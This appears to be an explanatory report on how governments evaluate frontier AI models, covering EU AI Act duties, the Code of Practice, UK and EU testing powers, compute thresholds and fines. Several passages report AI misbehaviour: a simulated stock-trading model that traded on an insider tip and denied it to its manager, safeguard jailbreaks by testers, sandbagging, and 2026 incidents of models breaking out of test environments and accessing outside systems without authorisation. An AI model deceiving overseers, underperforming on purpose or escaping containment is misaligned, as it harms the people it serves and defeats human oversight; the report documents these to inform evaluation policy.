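# Government evaluation of frontier AI models: legal duties, state testing institutes and the gaps in United States oversight

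## What does it mean for a government to evaluate a frontier AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable ones. A government evaluation of such a model is one in which a public authority, or someone following its rules, examines what the model can do and what harm it could cause. An evaluator might test whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards against giving such help withstand a determined attempt to break them. Governments do this in two main ways. The European Union is phasing in legal duties for the companies that develop the models. The United Kingdom runs a public institute whose own staff test the models.

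Both approaches emerged within nine months. On 1 November 2023 Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and published a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The signatories included the United States and China (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The next day, ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies met without China to discuss testing. The chair's summary of that session, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), left developers responsible for testing their own models and gave governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test them, before and after release. The summary was a non-binding statement of intent. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In April 2024 AISI and its new American counterpart, the Commerce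 Department centre now known as CAISI, agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU is a supranational body rather than a state, but it counts as a government here because its regulations bind companies directly in every member country. A footnote to the Bletchley participants' statement likewise defines "governments" to include international organisations acting within their powers.

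### Which models are at issue

A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the product a company builds around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters that screen inputs and outputs. The difference matters for testing because a filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give.

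"Frontier" is a relative term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced of the day, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model when better ones appear. Under the AI Act, a "general-purpose" AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

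A company would struggle to check its model against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. One exception is a model that only transcribes speech, which falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times that much computation, because it does only one job.

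Frontier models are a small group at the top of this large class. The AI Act has a further category for them, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently, for harms that arise from the spread of AI through society, such as lost jobs. Below, the term has only the AI Act's meaning.

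### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model, and the conclusions it can support depend on what the tester set out to measure. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, work. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do without being asked.

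The British institute's earliest work includes an example of each. For capability, the AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. For safeguards, it worked with the company Faculty AI to get around the protections on models then in use. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours. The propensity example came from Apollo Research, a testing organisation that set up a language model as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model had information that insider trading was illegal, and then received messages about the firm's poor finances and a tip about a coming merger. It bought the stock 70% of the time, and when the simulated manager asked about the tip, it frequently denied having had one. Apollo built this single scenario to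 show that such conduct was possible, so the 70% figure does not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

These results describe models that are now several generations old, but they still show why one kind of test cannot replace another. A high microbiology score doesn't show whether a model will refuse to help a poisoner, and a model that does refuse may still deceive its user. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers some quantitative support for measuring propensity separately from capability. It builds on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. The paper extends this method to cover behavioural tendencies. In its experiments, systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in ways that could be predicted from tendencies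 such as risk aversion or a willingness to make claims beyond their knowledge. The tendencies tested were mild, and it is unclear whether the method would work as well for deception.

A model may score low on a capability test because the test is poor. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance by rewording instructions, letting it use tools, or giving it more attempts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that weak elicitation understates a model's capabilities, while elicitation tuned too closely to one test can overstate them.

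A capability score also does not measure how much the model adds to what people could already do. Human uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only a search engine. The British institute acknowledged that its early study of cyberattacks had no baseline of people working without a model. Security experts scored the models' performance on each stage of an attack, and the institute's conclusion that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks rested on expert judgement.

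### Independence and access

An evaluation is independent if the developer neither employs nor directs the people who carry it out. Government institutes and private auditors can both meet this standard, but an auditor whom the developer pays has an obvious reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of these "auditee pays" arrangements, and the alternatives, in an appendix. Public funding removes that pressure, but publicly funded testers still depend on the developer for access and may hesitate to offend it for fear of losing that access.

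Testers' access to models varies widely. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by depth. At the shallowest level, the tester has only the public interface, like any customer. Filters and refusals hide part of what the model can do, query limits make it hard to collect enough data, and the model is already on the market by the time the tester finds a danger.

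Testers can learn much more if the developer gives them the model before release, switches off the filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If a tester asks the ordinary version for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns about the safeguard but almost nothing about what the model could do without it. With the helpful-only version, the tester can measure that capability directly, then check how well the safeguard contains it in the ordinary version. Charnock and colleagues still call this "black-box" access, because the tester sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

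"Grey-box" access is partial. Testers may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The probabilities help with rare behaviour because testers can use them to estimate directly how likely a response is. Testers who can only collect answers might need thousands of attempts to catch a response that appears once in ten thousand. "White-box" access extends to the model's internal states and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Testers can then look for hidden behaviour that questioning alone would miss. The weights can stay on the developer's computers, since testers can work on site or through a controlled connection. Some developers publish their weights, which lets a government test the model without asking anyone, but a published model can't be recalled.

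Besides access to the model, a developer may give evaluators documents on what went into the training data, how its filters work and what its own tests found, or it may share very little of this. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI assured METR, an outside evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR would have learned far more from full reports and transcripts, including whether a low score in the company's tests reflected a real limit or a careless test. Testers also need time. With less than three weeks, they can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed.

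Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who can fine-tune a model can learn how to remove its safeguards, and a model's word probabilities can reveal its size and design to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think that secure connections, confidentiality agreements and time-limited accounts can probably contain these risks, as they do when auditors visit companies in other industries. This argument relies on an analogy, and a leak of frontier weights would be harder to remedy than most leaks of financial accounts.

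### Compute thresholds and the arithmetic behind them

No government can examine every model in depth, so a law has to specify which ones deserve attention. Laws usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares this with the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and with a vetoed Californian bill that instead set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Computation appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training ends and it combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

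For a common type of language model, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, chiefly its weights), and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four.

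Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20% above the European threshold and far below the American one. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes ten times as much computation, 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds.

Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take four weeks to train the smaller model.

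The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate their computation. The Commission also accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. For the smaller model, that allows anything from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

A more serious weakness is that computation is only a proxy for capability, which can also grow in other ways. In the EU, the Commission counts the computation used for fine-tuning before release and for generating private training data. It leaves out the computation used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller "student" learns to imitate, so a student can inherit abilities from a much larger computation than its own total shows. The total also excludes inference, the computation a model uses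 each time it answers. Developers now get large improvements by letting models work through a problem at length before they reply, and they add software that lets a model plan and use tools.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a model below a threshold might equal one above it if given enough computation at the time of use, known as inference. It also notes that many of the techniques for using more inference stopped helping beyond a certain point, and that a model of GPT-4's generation could not have made good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. As a possible remedy, it suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training equips them to benefit from long computation. Lawmakers have not taken up the idea of counting inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the regimes that rely on training thresholds and found none that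 attaches a duty to inference.

That weakens compute thresholds but does not make them useless. *Beyond Training* reports that even writers sympathetic to thresholds want capability tests and monitoring after release as well. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. To use that power well, the Commission needs evidence of what the model can do, which a FLOP count does not provide.

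### Four questions to ask of any regime

Laws and institutes differ so much in form that their names are a poor guide to what they do. It is more useful to compare them by who does the testing, whether anyone can compel access, what happens after a bad result, and what the public gets to see.

The evaluator may be the developer, a private auditor or the state, and a law that requires "evaluation" may mean only that the company must test itself. The AI Act's basic duty is of this kind. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it and document the adversarial tests. The legal power to compel testing matters most when relations between the developer and the government deteriorate. A developer that volunteers its model can set the terms, shorten the testing period or decline next time, and a government without legal power can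 do little in response except make the matter public.

A bad result may oblige a developer to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, or it may lead only to a private warning. In 2024 the British institute called itself a "secondary check" rather than a regulator. It did not set out to declare any system safe, and it left release decisions to the companies. Where a company can be fined for failing to run a test, it meets that duty by running the test, even if the result is alarming.

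Publication lets outsiders judge whether the testers were competent and whether the company acted on their findings, but it can also make tests less reliable. The British institute kept its methods confidential to prevent gaming and planned to release only some of its results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise recommends keeping test questions or answers private, because a model may score higher on questions that appeared in its training data than on unfamiliar ones.

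## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose models, and from when?

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) deal with general-purpose models. The duties fall on a model's "provider", the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. Selling access through a programming interface or putting the model into a free chatbot or phone app counts as supplying it. These duties apply wherever the provider is based.

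Every provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks it creates, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

### The three dates

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines. It had announced in 2025 that it would fine providers that did not fully comply by that date. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

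The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change any of these dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some biometric systems, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The EU said it did this because the technical standards for those systems were late and national authorities were not ready. The omnibus rewrote parts of Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's timetable, but did not change the paragraphs on general-purpose models. Its only change to Articles 51 to 56 concerns the legal force of codes of practice.

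### Duties on every provider

A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must give this documentation to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. It must also give companies that build the model into their own products documentation that helps them understand the model's abilities and limits. Its copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect works that rights holders have reserved from use. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

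At this level, the Act requires the provider to record its evaluation results, but it sets no test for dangerous capabilities and lets the provider decide what to evaluate.

Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If a provider publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, it does not have to prepare either set of documents or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires large users to pay. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk.

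A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts it as one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

### Systemic risk: notification and how to contest it

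Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties continue throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin at the start of the large training run that gives the model its general abilities.

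A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company.

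A provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Evidence could include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and details of the model's size, data and design. The Commission does not grant an exception on the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

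The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so it should become easier for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to qualify as an exception as newer models become more capable.

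A separate procedure applies to models that the Commission has designated based on their capabilities or impact. Their providers can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Act is less clear about models that a company never releases. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal work, provided that the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so it is uncertain how far those duties apply to a frontier model that its developer keeps in-house.

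### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or what it must do with the results. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk, and it sets out a process that companies commit to by signing the Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

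The company first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework defines risk levels, the protections the company will add at each level, and the points in development at which it will run quick tests. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

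The company must then identify the systemic risks its model poses. For every model, it must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each one could come about.

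The company then analyses each risk, partly through evaluations. It must include open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and it must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or other misusers could. Its testers should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they should guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.

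The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have defined its own measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It compares the model with these levels, allows a safety margin for weak tests or safeguards that might fail, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, or recall it if it is already on sale, then add protections and repeat the assessment.

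The company records its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. The report contains all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It is due by the time of release, although a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 business days. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the report's conclusions.

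After release, the company has to report serious incidents if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was a cause. The time limits run from when it learns that the model was involved. It has two days if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

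### When outside evaluators must take part

The Code calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own testers. They take part in the full assessment before a release, and in later full assessments when a company has to update its Model Report. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They also need expertise in the risk concerned, adequate security and, if they will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The definition does not specify how large a fee would make an evaluator financially dependent.

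A company can go without them in two situations. One is when it has made an early and genuine search and found nobody qualified. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A company whose search fails must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, although minor increases are disregarded if they do not materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the two models that indicates a material increase in risk. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for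 biological weapons.

A model qualifies as a reference model if it has been through the Code's full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company can therefore compare a new model with an old one that no outsider has tested. This weakness matters mainly for smaller models that are still above the compute threshold, because a new frontier model will normally outscore anything from before July 2025.

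After release, the company must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model meets the same "similarly safe or safer" test. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

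The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted an early draft that would have had companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final clause on external evaluators does not name the AI Office as a tester, and it contains the two exceptions. The Commission plans to be lenient at first because there are still few outside evaluators and their methods may be inconsistent.

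### Who has signed, and what signing changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, September 2026) lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign (PPC Land, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

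Signing the Code changes how a company proves compliance but not its legal duties, which are the same for Meta as for Google. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, and may count that in the company's favour when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must explain its own methods, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

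A company that follows an official European technical standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code also does not give a company that presumption. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

The omnibus made only one change to the chapter on models. In 2026, it removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to approve a code by a formal act that gave it "general validity" throughout the EU. The EU reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission can still judge a code adequate, as it has done with the current Code, but it has lost the most direct way of extending that Code to companies that have refused to sign it, such as Meta.

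### Two models, two sets of dates

Take two models that both exceed 10^25 FLOP, one released in June 2025 and the other on 15 September 2026.

The June 2025 model was on the market before the duties began, so its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider does not have to retrain the model to fix past problems if that is impossible or disproportionately hard, but it must disclose and justify the gaps. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. On that reading, an improved version released in late 2026 would keep the 2027 deadline if the provider built it on the original run. The June 2025 model also predates the Code, so it could serve as a safe reference model.

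The September 2026 model gets no extra time. Suppose that its provider has signed the Code, and that on 2 February 2026 it plans a training run of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it uses all the time it is allowed, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 16 February 2026 | Notify the Commission |
| 16 March 2026 | Approve its framework |
| 21 July 2026 | Open a 20-day public call for outside evaluators, if it has none |
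| 18 August 2026 | Start the main evaluations, allowing 20 business days |
| 15 September 2026 | Release the model with its documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary and Model Report in place |
| 6 October 2026 | Deliver the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one |
| 15 March 2027 | Update the Model Report, if the model is still among its most capable |

The July and August dates follow from the Code's suggested periods and are not fixed deadlines. They leave no time to act on a bad result, so a careful company would start earlier. The Commission could enforce the Act against this provider from the day of release, because the Commission's powers began six weeks before that.

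### Too heavy, or too trusting?

Companies that object to these rules complain of both cost and vagueness. When Meta refused to sign the Code, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The wording gives him some support. Signatories must often use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and in many places they must do what is "appropriate" or "adequate" without being given a number. A company may not learn whether its testing was good enough until the AI Office tells it. The work is also continuous, because signatories must report regularly, assign staff to each area of risk, and keep records for years.

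When the Commission published its guidelines, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said they gave "legal certainty on the scope" of the duties (EUbusiness, 2025). They clarify which companies the rules cover, but not how much testing is enough. A better defence of the loose wording is that test methods change quickly, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. As for cost, the heaviest duties fall on the few companies that can afford to train models above the threshold, and several of them commissioned outside tests before the duties began. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports, and nobody has to repeat an assessment that is still valid.

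Civil-society groups object that the Code trusts providers too much. A company decides what level of risk is acceptable, chooses its outside evaluators, and judges whether a model is similar enough to an older one to skip outside evaluation. The public may see little of this, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive details.

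Defenders of the Code can point out that it was never meant to replace the law. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting described the safety chapter as a voluntary way to comply with one part of the Act's duties. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that may also influence expectations outside Europe. The AI Office also sees far more than the public does. It receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law forbids this, and can ask for more samples from any relevant evaluation. A company that sets its risk levels too generously has to defend them in writing to an authority that can fine it. How much that restrains companies depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise to find flaws in their reasoning and is willing to act on them.

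## How can the EU's AI Office test a model itself and enforce the rules?

Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the Commission to step in. The Office can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that has built a product on the model. It also launched a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

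*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate, from demanding information to evaluating a model to ordering changes. A fine can come at any stage, because refusing to cooperate is itself an offence.

### From a letter to a recall

A case normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents the provider must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. Before the Commission sends the request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the company's testing and safeguards. The Office can choose to hold further dialogues before it demands access to a model or orders changes.

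The Office can then test the model, but it must first consult the AI Board, on which every member country has a representative, and it needs one of the two grounds in Article 92. The first is that it wants to check whether the provider is complying and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it has to request information before it tests. The second is that it wants to investigate EU-wide risks from a model in the systemic-risk category, "in particular" after an alert from its scientific panel. The Office can use this second ground without suspecting a breach, and the words "in particular" mean that it does not strictly need an alert either.

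Under the Act, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the procedure and took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission ask for much more, including the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand everything that the provider's employees can see. It can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record what the testers do, which stops the company from learning the tests. The British institute, by contrast, relies on companies' consent.

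Providers must also make sure that no technical constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. Such constraints could include filters and refusals, although the regulation does not mention helpful-only versions.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best-qualified testers, since the companies that build frontier models are also the main customers for testing. The provider of the model being tested can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

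If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so it needs the capacity to test models before it can use this power. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

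If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But it must also find, on an initial review, that the provider has broken the Act. If a model turns out to be dangerous even though its provider followed every rule, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

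The panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members. The experts advise the Office on how to classify and evaluate models. Under Article 90, the panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use any of its powers after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to act.

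These alerts were supposed to cover the year before enforcement began. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Office expected to act on them from August 2025. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could raise an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

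The panel's members are independent of the companies, but some have worked on the rules or for the Office. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, and Alessandro Abate, whom the Office has appointed as its lead scientific adviser. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control and AI that improves itself. The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December.

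### How large a fine, and how a provider can contest it

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is turnover in euros:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and 15,000,000

A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of it rather than 3%. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows up to 6%.

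The same ceiling applies to four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, and defying an order. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such ceiling. A company therefore can't count on a smaller fine for refusing access than for a violation that an evaluation might reveal. In every case the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

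The provider can defend itself at several points. Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally give reasons and allow at least ten working days for a response. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can't exceed 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider receives every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out, but normally only named outside lawyers and experts can see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

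The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. This gives the Commission time to build a case, but a fine could come long after the model has gone out of use.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many were about copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training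 data or had ignored informal questions.

The Commission sent the safety questions to some, but not all, developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

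Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

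In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies and had sent them requests. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient. The formal requests matter because the Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after it has gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient.

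By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine. The requests are a step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The two incidents also raise the question of whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin cites lawyers who say this exempts the companies' internal tests. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they apply the duties from the start of the main training run. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition. The companies' argument would be weaker for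 a model that was already on sale when it escaped. If the lawyers are right, the Office could question a company about the model it sells but not about the more dangerous one it is still testing.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

The EU had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the most powerful models of 2026. The model has strong hacking abilities, and since June Anthropic had released it only to a limited number of approved partners. The Commission negotiated for access, and on 10 September a spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

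ENISA got access three months after the first partners, so it was not early access. ENISA has no power to enforce the Act's rules on models, and the spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic rather than to a legal demand. By then, the Commission had had the power to demand access for more than five weeks. That power may have helped the talks, but neither side has said so.

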